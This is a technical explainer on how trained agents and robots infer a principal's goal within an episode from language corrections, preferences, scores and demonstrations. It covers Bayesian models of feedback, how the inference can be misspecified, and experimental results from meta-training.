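# How trained agents use corrections, scores and preferences to work out a goal within an episode

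## What it means to learn a goal from feedback without retraining

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as the controller of a robot arm or a language model that edits files on request. Most current agents are neural networks. A network's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its input, which usually includes a record of recent events. The standard ways of giving an agent a goal change its weights. A designer writes a reward function (a rule that scores behavior) and trains the agent to score well, or people perform the task and the agent learns to imitate them. Both methods have drawbacks. *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) points out that reward functions take manual engineering and that imitation requires a person who can do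 the task.

Someone who shares a kitchen with a robot would find it easier to tell it what is wrong and have it adjust than to retrain it. Researchers have trained agents to use feedback in this way. The principal is the person whose goal the agent should serve, though in experiments a program often takes that person's place. An episode is one run of interaction with a fixed goal. It may include several attempts, and the agent's memory is cleared before the next episode. In-context adaptation is a change in the agent's behavior based on what it has observed during the episode, while its weights stay fixed.

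### One comment, two uses

Suppose a robot reaches for the blue cup and the principal says "no, the other cup." One option is to store the remark with a record of what the robot saw and did, and train on it later so that the robot becomes less likely to reach for the blue cup in similar situations. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents this way. A second model reads the user's reply to each action and rates the action +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a usable correction, the second model condenses it into a short hint. The agent's own model then recomputes the probabilities of the words in its original response with the hint added to its prompt, and training moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward these new ones. In simulations with users from different professions, the model matched a user's preferences after about ten sessions.

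The other use needs no training step. The remark enters the agent's input, and the agent computes its next action from that longer input. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, write this as

$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, C_t),$$

where $A_t$ is the next block of actions, $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions in the current attempt, $C_t$ holds instructions, corrections and other evidence about the task, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. "No, the other cup" changes $C_t$ and leaves $\theta$ alone.

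A spoken correction can change what a robot does immediately and also serve later as training data. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses one network to issue short verbal instructions and another to turn them into arm movements. When a person spoke up, their words temporarily replaced the first network's instruction, and success on long tasks such as packing a bag rose from 15% to 50%. The researchers later fine-tuned the first network on the saved corrections, and it then produced better instructions by itself, raising success from 15% to 45%.

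Feedback that a model reads while working differs from feedback used in training mostly in how long its effect lasts. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, make this their main distinction: the first redirects one episode, while the second changes everything the model does afterwards. Which is better depends on the feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, note that a model loses an in-context improvement once the feedback is gone, but that training on a refinement meant for one case can make it default behavior. For example, if a person steers a robot away from a blue cup only because it is dirty today, training on that correction could wrongly teach the robot to always avoid blue cups.

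Keeping a remark in context doesn't settle how widely it applies, though. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied remarks such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to one's boss, and found that models with the remark simply placed in their prompt also applied it where it was irrelevant. The advantage of context is that the mistake goes away when the remark does. (Even this depends on the design. As Huang and colleagues observe, an external notebook can carry a remark into later tasks without any training, and a system can update weights during a task and then reset them.)

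A remark in the input does not guarantee a reaction, either. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the cup example on 13 configurations of vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In simulation, the robots completed 95.8% of the original object-handling tasks, but only 1.6% when the instruction switched to a different object partway through. Many finished the original task before turning to the new one. Part of the problem was physical, since a scripted routine that opened the gripper and drew the arm back raised success from 2% to 38% for one model and from 8% to 48% for another. *RoboThink* (2026) found the same pattern with a different remedy. A policy that had already started on another task completed the corrected one in 7% of episodes, and in 91% if the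 robot first retraced its own commands. So some of these failures occur because the arm is in a state that was never paired with the new instruction in training, and better understanding of the words would not have fixed them.

### The two loops of meta-training

If agents do not react to corrections by default, someone has to train them to. Meta-training means training across many tasks so that the agent learns how to adapt to a new one in context. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop is adaptation within one episode. The agent acts, observes what happens and how the principal responds, and acts differently. For the agents discussed here, the weights stay fixed throughout. The outer loop runs across episodes: a training algorithm looks at how well the agent did, adjusts the weights, and starts the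 agent on another task with another goal. When tasks differ only in their goals, the quantity that the outer loop increases is roughly

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g)}\left[\,\sum_{k=K}^{H} G_g(\tau_k)\right].$$

Here $g$ is a goal drawn from the training distribution $p(g)$, $\tau_k$ is the agent's $k$-th attempt out of $H$, and $G_g(\tau_k)$ is the reward that attempt earns under $g$. Attempts before the $K$-th do not count, so the agent is free to use them to find out what the principal wants.

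*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) gives a simple example. Two neural networks, a principal and an assistant, move around a five-by-five grid that holds ten objects of two kinds (lemons and plums in one version). Only the principal knows which kind to collect. Both agents get +1 for each object of the right kind and −1 for each of the wrong kind, but the assistant gets no reward information until the episode is over. Its memory resets at the start of each ten-step episode, and its weights change only after a batch of episodes. So during an episode, it can learn the goal only from what the principal does.

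Watching the principal is useful because the goal varies between episodes. Suppose lemons are the target in a share $p$ of the episodes and plums in the rest. An assistant that always collects lemons earns on average $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ per object. With $p=1$ this habit is perfect, and attention to the principal adds nothing that the outer loop could reward. With $p=\tfrac12$ it earns zero, the same as standing still or always collecting plums. An assistant that infers the target from the principal's behavior, and is right with probability $q$, earns $2q-1$ whatever the mix. It earns more than either fixed habit when $q$ exceeds the share of the more common target. An assistant can easily fall short of that threshold if the training goals vary only a little. With human principals, the trained assistants went after the wrong fruit in 12% of episodes, so $q$ was about 0.88. If lemons had been the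 target in 95% of the training episodes, always collecting lemons would have earned more than inferring the target with that accuracy.

The experiments fit this reasoning. An assistant without memory, which could not accumulate evidence over the episode, moved about 80% of the time but never picked up an object. With memory, the assistant earned 1.3 points per episode, and the pair's total was 4.6, compared with 4.0 for a principal alone and 4.9 when the assistant could see the goal directly. In a second version, the principal lost 0.4 points for every move. The assistant with memory then earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points, and even the one without memory earned 1.3, presumably because the principal's current position was sometimes enough to infer the goal.

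Beck and colleagues put the general point in terms of hidden state. The goal is a part of the situation that stays constant during the episode and that the agent cannot see, so the best policy has to depend on the history of observations and not just on the latest one. The outer loop need not use rewards directly to produce such a policy. Co-Reyes and colleagues first trained a near-optimal expert for each task and then taught one model to imitate the experts' actions, given the corrections it had received. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, apply the two loops to language models: the model revises its answers within a conversation, and reinforcement learning updates its weights afterwards. (Some agents also observe their own reward while they act.)

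In meta-training, the outer loop shapes adaptation only for the kinds of tasks and signals that occur in training. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early agents of this type did well only on tasks close to their training tasks. One hypothesis is that they identified the training task most similar to the new one and then behaved as if they were doing that task. Later agents have generalized further, for reasons that were still unclear at the time of the survey.

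Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, suspect a related problem in ordinary robot data, which pairs one instruction with a whole recorded run. Because the instruction stays the same while the movements change, a network can use it just to identify the task and rely on the camera for everything else. When the researchers retrained models on the same recordings with a description of each segment, the robots moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of evaluated cases, up from about 53%, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Task success did not consistently improve.

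If lemons were the target throughout training, the assistant that always collects lemons has learned a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of such an unintended goal in new situations, even though the training signal was correct (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). In one of the paper's examples, an agent skillfully kept following a bad demonstrator while its reward fell. Goal misgeneralization differs from a faulty reward function, where the training signal is wrong, and from a plain breakdown, where the agent no longer does anything competently.

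### Four kinds of signal

A goal signal is anything the agent observes that carries information about what the principal wants. The assistant in the grid relied on the principal's movements, but people usually signal their goals more deliberately. One way is a language correction, a phrase given in response to the agent's behavior that describes how to improve it. For example, a household robot puts a mug on the top shelf, and the principal says, "lower, next to the plates." To use this correction, the robot needs grounding, a link from the words to the behaviors they refer to. It has to work out which shelf is lower and which arm movement gets the mug there.

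In a demonstration, the principal performs the task while the agent watches. If the principal wipes a counter, the robot has to work out which features of the performance matter, which might be the direction of the strokes or only that the crumbs are gone. Demonstrations convey a lot of information but take effort to give. Woodward and colleagues add that they may convey more than the agent needs; when a robot is emptying the dishwasher, pointing at the right drawer can be enough.

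Scalar feedback and preferences require less from the principal. Scalar feedback is a single number, such as two stars out of five for a folded towel, or a bare success-or-failure label. A preference is a statement that one of two actions or attempts is better than the other. For example, the robot loads the dishwasher twice, and the principal picks the second result. Both are evaluative feedback, as are praise and blame, because the principal judges the behavior without saying what to do instead.

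Real remarks often combine a judgment with a direction. In "no, the other cup," the "no" is a judgment and the rest is a direction. Wang and colleagues extract the two separately because judgments are available more often. Nearly any reply can be used to judge the previous action, but a brief "thanks, looks good" contains no direction to turn into a hint.

### Which goal, and how to reach it

Feedback can also differ in whether it concerns the goal or how to reach it. The two kinds can look alike, and both can raise the success rate, but an agent has to use them differently. "No, the other cup" requires a robot to revise its idea of what the principal wants, while "Tilt your hand, it's slipping" requires it to change how it acts in pursuit of the same goal.

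The studies above differ in how much the agent must learn about the goal itself and how much about reaching it. In the grid, the agent can easily move to an object and only has to work out which kind to collect. In Klissarov and colleagues' study, the goal of answering the problem correctly is clear from the start, and the teacher's comments help the model find the answer. Better use of such comments is evidence that the model solves problems better with help, but little evidence about whether it could work out an unstated goal. Co-Reyes and colleagues see an advantage in language's ability to convey both the goal and how to achieve it, but this can also make experiments with language corrections hard to interpret.

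Robots can have one of the two abilities without the other. In *RoboThink*, feedback about the robot's motion corrected a drift in the arm but did not correct a misunderstood instruction. Park and colleagues separate "What-level" instructions, which specify the task, from "How-level" ones, which specify how to carry it out. They tested How-level corrections on 390 failed runs of three general-purpose models. When they added a correction to the instruction and repeated the run with the same random seed, 12.8% of the failed runs succeeded. With the content of the correction reversed, 11.8% succeeded, and with a new seed and no correction, 28.2% did. The reversed correction is the fairer comparison because it also kept the original seed, and it suggests that the content of the corrections made almost no difference. Two other models, designed to follow task instructions more closely, did not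 clearly benefit from that content either.

The wording of a remark does not always show which type it is. Park and colleagues class "grasp the carrot by its green end" as a How-level instruction, because the task is to put the carrot on a plate. But a principal may also care about the grip itself, which makes it part of the goal. Huang and colleagues mention that a robot can place an object at the correct destination and still violate a requirement to grasp it by the handle. An agent that treats such a requirement as advice will drop it as soon as it finds an easier grip. The opposite mistake is to treat all advice as required, in which case the agent will keep obeying "slower" after the full glass is safely on the table.

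## How a single signal narrows down the possible goals

When a principal says "no, the other cup", what the agent can infer about their goal depends on what else they could have said or done at that moment, and on how reliably they pick the most fitting option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) turned this idea into a general model of feedback in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*.

### Signals as choices

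In their model, a principal who gives a signal chooses an option $c$ from a choice set $C$. A grounding function $\psi$ links each option to a robot behavior. The model needs this link because reward functions score behaviors, and a sentence has no score of its own. The principal tends to choose options whose behaviors earn more reward under the goal $g$:

$$P(c\mid g)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,G_g(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,G_g(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

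As before, $G_g$ is the reward under goal $g$, averaged over behaviors if an option stands for several. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the principal chooses. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and at large $\beta$ they almost always choose the best option. This is the Boltzmann model of choice, which economists and psychologists also use. Jeon and colleagues justify it by showing that it makes the fewest assumptions (has maximum entropy) about a person whose choices fall short of the best by a given average amount.

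With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model of preferences:

$$P(\tau_1\text{ over }\tau_2\mid g)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[G_g(\tau_1)-G_g(\tau_2)]\big)}$$

Only the difference in reward matters. At $\beta=1$, the principal picks the better attempt 73% of the time if it is one point better, and 95% of the time if it is three points better.

The agent observes the choice and has to reason back to the goal, which it can do with Bayes' rule:

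$$P(g\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(c\mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability the agent gives to goal $g$ before the signal. A goal gains probability if it made the observed choice more likely than the other goals did on average. If the principal gives several signals independently, the agent can apply the rule once for each. If $\beta$ is very large, each signal rules out every goal under which another option would have been better.

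To apply the model to a new type of feedback, a designer has to specify the choice set and the grounding:

| Signal | What the principal chooses from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every way they could have performed the task | That performance |
| Comparison | The two attempts on offer | That attempt |
| Physical correction | Every push they could have given the robot's arm | The robot's planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
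| Language | Every instruction that would make sense here | Any behavior that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | For +1, what the robot did; for −1, what the principal had expected |
| Switching off | Switching the robot off or leaving it alone | For "off," stopping where it is; for leaving it alone, the rest of its plan |

The last row implies that a principal who watches and does nothing has also given a signal. For language, the choice set lets the agent infer more than the literal meaning. For example, a robot that never moves obeys the instruction "do not go into the water." But a principal who wanted it to stay still could have said so, so the robot can conclude that they probably want it to go somewhere. Language corrections fit the same scheme if the options are the phrases the principal might have used about the last attempt, and the grounding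 links each phrase to a change in that attempt.

The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near a patch of lava and a person who could either push it onto another path or switch it off. When every available push led through lava, the person usually switched the robot off, and a robot that considered the unused pushes became more confident that lava was bad. When the person pushed the robot instead, it could infer that reaching the destination mattered. But if the person had picked the type of feedback at random, a robot that drew conclusions from that choice ended up with badly distorted beliefs. Misjudging how carefully the person chose did little damage to the robot's beliefs as long as the person had chosen with at least moderate care.

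### A grid with 32 possible goals

A small example shows how much signals can differ. A robot moves around a grid of four by four squares, each holding a different object. The principal wants it to reach either a particular square or a particular object, wherever that object happens to be. That makes 32 hypotheses. If all are equally likely, the robot's uncertainty is $\log_2 32=5$ bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The value of a signal is the average amount by which it reduces this uncertainty:

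$$I=\sum_g P(g)\sum_{c}P(c\mid g)\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid g)}{P(c)}$$

Suppose the robot goes to a square and the principal says "right square" or "wrong square." Hearing "right" leaves two hypotheses, a gain of 4 bits, but this happens only one time in 16. Hearing "wrong" leaves 30 hypotheses, a gain of about 0.09 bits. The average gain is $\tfrac1{16}\cdot 4+\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot 0.09\approx 0.34$ bits.

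A comparison can provide more information. The robot makes one attempt that ends at the left edge and another that ends at the right edge of the same row, and the principal picks the one that ended closer to the goal. If the principal never makes mistakes, the answer eliminates half of the hypotheses and provides 1 bit of information. If the principal picks the better attempt only 73% of the time, the answer eliminates none of them. Each hypothesis on the favored side rises from 3.1% to 4.6%, and each one on the other side falls to 1.7%. This answer provides only 0.16 bits, so six like it provide less information than one from a principal who makes no mistakes.

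Now let the principal name a compass direction, with eight to choose from, or say "here." An inner square of the grid has one row on one side and two on the other, and the same goes for columns. Four of the nine possible answers therefore identify a single square, another four leave two squares, and one leaves four. The average gain is

$$4\cdot\tfrac1{16}\cdot4+4\cdot\tfrac2{16}\cdot3+\tfrac4{16}\cdot2=3\text{ bits}.$$

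From a corner, the same kind of answer gives only about 1.6 bits of information, because a single direction can cover nine squares. So where the robot chooses to go affects how much the principal can tell it.

If the principal demonstrates the task by walking to the correct square, the robot gains 4 bits but still doesn't know whether the goal is the square or the object on it. As long as the objects stay where they are, both goals call for the same behavior, so no number of further demonstrations, scores, comparisons or directions can distinguish them. One sentence, such as "I want the plum, wherever it is", settles the question. An agent that guesses this last bit wrong has adopted a proxy goal, and will keep succeeding until somebody moves the plum.

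### What can break the inference

The robot in the grid had correct information about the principal's options and reliability, the meaning of the principal's signals, and the possible goals. A real agent has to make assumptions about all of these.

The agent may be wrong about which options the principal was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper, fuller pack in the same store. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

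Freedman and colleagues simulated five types of this error with robots in grids containing lava. The median loss of reward, compared with a robot given the person's real options, was zero for every type. But the average loss in the worst type was about nine times that of the next worst. In that type, the robot's assumed set of options left out some real ones and included better ones that the person did not have. For example, suppose a person has only two bad paths to choose from and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set leaves out the worse path and includes several with less lava, the robot infers that the person is seeking out lava, when the person was avoiding it. The researchers suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst type less likely, though it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to assume an extra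 option.

Overestimating $\beta$ affects the agent differently from underestimating it. Suppose the principal in the grid picks the worse attempt by mistake. An agent that expects them to be right 73% of the time lowers the odds of the true goal, relative to a goal on the other side, by a factor of 2.7. An agent that expects 99% lowers them by a factor of 99 and needs more later evidence to recover. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the probability that the agent's model assigns to that choice under the true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. Assuming too low a $\beta$ makes the agent less confident, but if the principal chooses perfectly, no other goal will fit the evidence better than the true one.

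Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a low $\beta$ when no good estimate is available. They also recommend estimating $\beta$ separately for each type of feedback, by asking the person to give feedback for a goal the agent already knows. They tried this estimation with seven people, who demonstrated paths through a grid using deliberately slippery controls. The agent learned more from these demonstrations with an estimated $\beta$ than with the usual default of 1. For comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly, the estimate did no worse than the default. The study is small, and a single number cannot capture every kind of human error. In simulations, estimating $\beta$ helped when the person was short-sighted but not when they were too optimistic about how their actions would turn out.

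A wrong grounding can leave the agent worse off than no signal at all. Suppose the robot stands on the inner square nearest the top left corner, and its goal is toward the bottom right. The principal stands on the opposite side of the grid and says "up and to the left," which is correct from where they are. On the robot's map, only one square lies in that direction. If the robot treats the instruction as certain, it assigns the true goal a probability of zero, which no later use of Bayes' rule can raise. With a lower $\beta$, the robot could recover, but it would still misread the next direction in the same way. A robot can also easily misread praise and blame if it treats them as plain scores, because people often give them relative to what they expected.

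Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the agent's list, even if the true goal isn't there. If the principal says "wrong" because the robot crossed a wet patch, a robot that only considers destinations will count the remark against the square where it stopped. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a person who pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, when the robot has no hypothesis about distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian learner would treat the push as evidence about something else.

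Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate $\beta$ together with the goal. If the push looks almost random under every hypothesis, the estimated $\beta$ is low for all of them, and the robot can give the push less weight. But the more goals an agent can represent, the more easily one of them will fit a single push by accident, so Bobu and colleagues expect such an agent to need much more input before it can detect that the right goal is missing. A low $\beta$ could also mean that the person is clumsy. Feedback on a known goal might help tell these explanations apart. If the person is reliable on the known goal but appears erratic on the new one, a missing hypothesis becomes the more likely explanation.

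### When words beat rewards

Counting bits shows what one signal is worth, but an agent usually receives many and chooses what to try in between. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, studied how quickly an agent can learn if it receives feedback in words and never sees its reward. A hypothesis in their theory is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine both the reward and the feedback for every action. The true hypothesis has to be among those the agent considers, and there are three further conditions:

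- Given any hypothesis, the agent can work out how much reward each action would earn.
- The agent has a verifier, which checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback on an action. It returns a loss $\ell$ of 0 if so, and a penalty of up to 1 if not.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that no other hypothesis fits it better on average than the true one.

The verifier can rule out hypotheses without knowing the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the agent bets on heads. If the feedback is "match," the verifier rules out 0 and keeps the other two. If the feedback is "miss" with the comment that the coin seems to favor tails, the verifier could rule out 0.5. In this theory, the agent only needs to recognize which hypotheses the principal's words contradict, whereas the model of Jeon and colleagues requires it to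 predict which words the principal would choose.

To measure how hard a task is, Xu and colleagues ask how long an agent can keep meeting actions whose reward it cannot yet predict. An action $a$ is independent of earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if two hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ exist such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2\quad\text{but}\quad |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|>\epsilon.$$

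Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the feedback that $\eta'$ would produce, $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}$ is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback, and $r_\eta(a)$ is the reward under $\eta$. Even if $\eta'$ is true, $\eta$ fits the feedback on all the earlier actions almost perfectly, but the two give the new action different rewards. The transfer eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it.

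For a task with $L$ steps and $K$ options at each step, where the agent earns a reward only if every step is right, the dimension grows as follows:

| What the agent hears after an attempt | Growth of the dimension | With 5 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether everything was right | $K^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step was the first wrong one | $KL$ | 50 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | $L$ | 5 |
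| The full solution | constant | 1 |

(The last column ignores constant factors.) In another example, the agent has to find a secret string of 20 bits. If someone tells it which bits of its guess are right, it knows the whole string after one attempt. If it only learns whether the whole guess is right, it can need about a million attempts.

Much of this gap comes from the all-or-nothing reward. If the reward were the number of correct bits, the agent could change one bit at a time and find the string in about 20 attempts. Words have the greatest advantage when the goal has many parts, the reward depends on getting all of them right, and the words refer to individual parts. The advantage is smaller on the grid, where a robot that starts on an inner square needs at most two directions to identify the target square, while "right" and "wrong" can take 15 attempts. On a larger $n \times n$ grid,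 it would need roughly $\log_2 n$ directions, compared with up to $n^2-1$ verdicts of "right" or "wrong".

Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from words is never harder than learning from rewards if the feedback distinguishes between hypotheses at least as well as the reward does. Random text fails this condition. Preferences and demonstrations can fail it too, because they show which behavior is better or best but not how much reward it earns. The timing of a comment can help it meet the condition. In Klissarov and colleagues' training method, the teacher comments only after a wrong answer, so the model learns from the comment's arrival alone that it failed.

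The theory comes with an algorithm, HELiX, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. Over $T$ attempts, its total shortfall from the best possible reward grows, ignoring logarithmic terms, no faster than $T^{3/4}\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension, so the average shortfall per attempt approaches zero. A version in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed and scored the hypotheses earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model when it reasoned once and acted.

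The guarantee weakens if the verifier systematically misreads feedback. An average error of $\Delta$ adds a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per attempt to the bound, and this term does not shrink with experience. If the maximum reward is 1, an error of 0.01 could add about 0.1. A task with a high dimension isn't necessarily hard. The dimension may be infinite even when the principal names the best action, which the agent can take without learning what the other actions would have earned.

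### Whether trained networks reason this way

A meta-trained network does not have to carry out this inference, because the outer loop reinforces good results without requiring the network to list hypotheses or apply Bayes' rule. But when an agent's only aim is to maximize average reward over its training tasks, the best possible behavior is that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows how those tasks are distributed. The Bayesian answer is therefore a useful standard for judging the network's behavior.

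*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with ideal Bayesian agents on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The two behaved alike, and their internal computations were similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other. However, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that the gap between a trained network and the ideal varies with the number and length of the training prompts.

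A description narrows down the possible goals much less when it might concern a different task. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, trained small networks to predict numbers from worked examples, with or without a description that pointed toward the correct rule. They measured a description's value by the number of examples it could replace. For an ideal reasoner, a very precise description is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it concerns a different task, it is worth only 4.7, because the reasoner cannot yet tell whether to trust it. Once the reasoner has seen 100 examples, which help it judge whether the description applies, the value rises to 83.5.

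A less precise description that was always relevant was worth 14.3 examples to the networks, compared with an ideal of 16.1. But networks that had seen 10% irrelevant descriptions in training had learned a fixed level of trust. They kept discounting descriptions when all of them were relevant, and obtained only 60% of the ideal value. If the same holds for robots, one trained with careless simulated principals would give too little weight to a careful person's words. Ordinary language models made too little use of very precise descriptions when they answered immediately, even though Nguyen and colleagues stated each description's precision and reliability in the prompt. Most came close to the ideal when they could reason first.

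Bayes-optimal behavior is not always desirable. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in an unfamiliar situation as if it knew exactly how uncertain it was. The paper modifies meta-training to produce agents that behave differently when they lack knowledge. If a principal's corrections fit none of the goals it trained on, such an agent might slow down or ask, instead of picking the closest match and continuing as an ideal Bayesian with the wrong list of goals would.

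## Training simulated and physical robots to act on spoken corrections

A small robot controller starts training with no knowledge of language, so it has to learn what corrections mean from the same experience that teaches it to act. In 2018, Co-Reyes and colleagues showed that meta-training can do both at once in simulation, with a program in place of the principal. Later researchers brought in real people and physical robots, and increasingly left the interpretation of words to general-purpose language models. (Many of these studies used typed or computer-generated corrections. A robot that accepts speech can convert it to text first, so the same methods apply.)

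### How Guiding Policies with Language works

Each episode begins with an instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square." The agent attempts the task, receives a correction and starts again from the beginning. This repeats until it succeeds or has received five corrections. The agent's network has three modules:

- The instruction module turns the words of the instruction into a vector, a list of numbers that later parts of the network can use.
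- The correction module produces a vector for each earlier attempt and the correction that followed it. It sees only a few snapshots of the attempt, such as every 25th step out of 100.
- The policy module takes both kinds of vector and the agent's current observation, and outputs a probability for each possible action.

After $n$ corrections, the policy module receives the average of their vectors:

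$$z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(\tau_j,c_j)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the $j$-th attempt, $c_j$ is the correction that followed it, and $f$ is the part of the network that combines the two. The average has the same size however many corrections there are, so the agent can take more of them than it received in training. But the average doesn't depend on their order, so the agent can work out which correction came last only from the content of the corrections and attempts, or from what it currently sees.

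The experts that the agent imitates in meta-training come from ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward function for each task. The training loop runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts a training task with its current weights.
2. The expert labels every state the agent passed through with the action it would have taken there.
3. A program compares the attempt with the task and writes a correction.
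4. The agent tries again with the correction in its input, and the expert labels the new attempt too.
5. After the agent has gone through all the tasks, the network trains on every label collected so far, and the loop starts again with the new weights.

This is a version of DAgger, an earlier method for imitation learning. In step 5, training raises

$$\sum \log \pi_\theta\big(a^*\mid s,\,L,\,\tau_{1:i},\,c_{1:i}\big),$$

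where $a^*$ is the expert's action in state $s$, $L$ is the instruction, and $\tau_{1:i}$ and $c_{1:i}$ are the attempts and corrections so far. It matters that the labels cover the agent's own states. An expert walks straight to the right room, so an agent that only imitated recordings of experts would never learn how to get out of the wrong one.

On a new task, the agent has only the instruction and the corrections, with no expert or reward. Meta-training, however, takes a lot of feedback. One of the two experiments used 51,000 corrections (five per task in each of six training rounds, across 1,700 tasks), so a program wrote them.

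### Rooms and blocks

That experiment takes place in a building with six rooms, each behind a door of a different color. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven grid of squares around it and cannot see through walls or closed doors. It has to find an object in one room and carry it to a colored goal square in another. Each task has five subgoals: enter the object's room, pick up the object, leave the room, enter the goal square's room, and go to the goal square. The correction is always the first subgoal that the agent failed to complete.

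The 18 kinds of object, six goal colors and 30 ordered pairs of rooms give 3,240 possible lists of subgoals. The agent trained on 1,700 tasks. The test tasks had lists that did not occur in training, so the agent had to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

In the second experiment, a simulated gripper pushes one of three blocks to a target among five fixed obstacles. The instruction names the block and an obstacle near the target, but not the target's exact position. The program randomly picks one of three types of correction: a direction ("Move a little left"), a relation ("Move left of the white block"), or the right block to push ("Touch the red block"). The agent trained on 750 of 1,000 layouts.

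| Corrections received | Completion in the rooms | Completion in block pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| None, but full information at the start | 0.73 | 0.96 |

In the rooms, completion is the average share of subgoals the agent completed. A value of 0.82 means the agent completed about four out of five subgoals on average, but many tasks could still be unfinished. In block pushing, completion is the share of the block's initial distance to the target that the agent eliminated. Completion starts high there because the instruction already gives a rough idea of where to go.

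In the rooms task, the instruction names the object and the goal square, so the agent only needs to find out which two rooms they are in. Two corrections would be enough if it acted perfectly on everything it was told, but it completed 65% of the subgoals after two and kept improving with more. Some of the later corrections must therefore have repeated earlier requests or made them more explicit, which helped the agent reach the goal more than identify it.

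An agent given all five subgoals from the start, but no corrections, completed 73%. The corrected agent matched this after three corrections and passed it after four. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that a short correction may be easier to turn into a change of behavior than a long list. But a correction also shows the agent where its last attempt went wrong, which the agent with the full list never found out.

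The gains extended somewhat beyond the training conditions. The agent received at most five corrections in training, but it still improved a little between the fifth and the tenth. When certain objects, such as green triangles, never appeared in training, it completed 75% of subgoals after five corrections, compared with 57% for the agent with the full list. These objects still combined a familiar color with a familiar shape, and Co-Reyes and colleagues leave new words and concepts to future work. Reinforcement learning on a single new task eventually did better than the corrected agent, but took more than 1,000 attempts to reach a similar level. The same agent barely improved in the rooms when it received only yes-or-no answers, so the content of the corrections mattered too.

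### Corrections or further instructions?

To find out which inputs the agent relied on, Co-Reyes and colleagues trained versions without some of them. Completion in the rooms after five corrections fell from 0.82 to 0.79 without the instruction, to 0.77 without the past attempts, and to 0.63 with only the latest correction. This last version got worse between the first correction and the second, from 0.49 to 0.44, because it tended to forget what it had done before and undo its progress.

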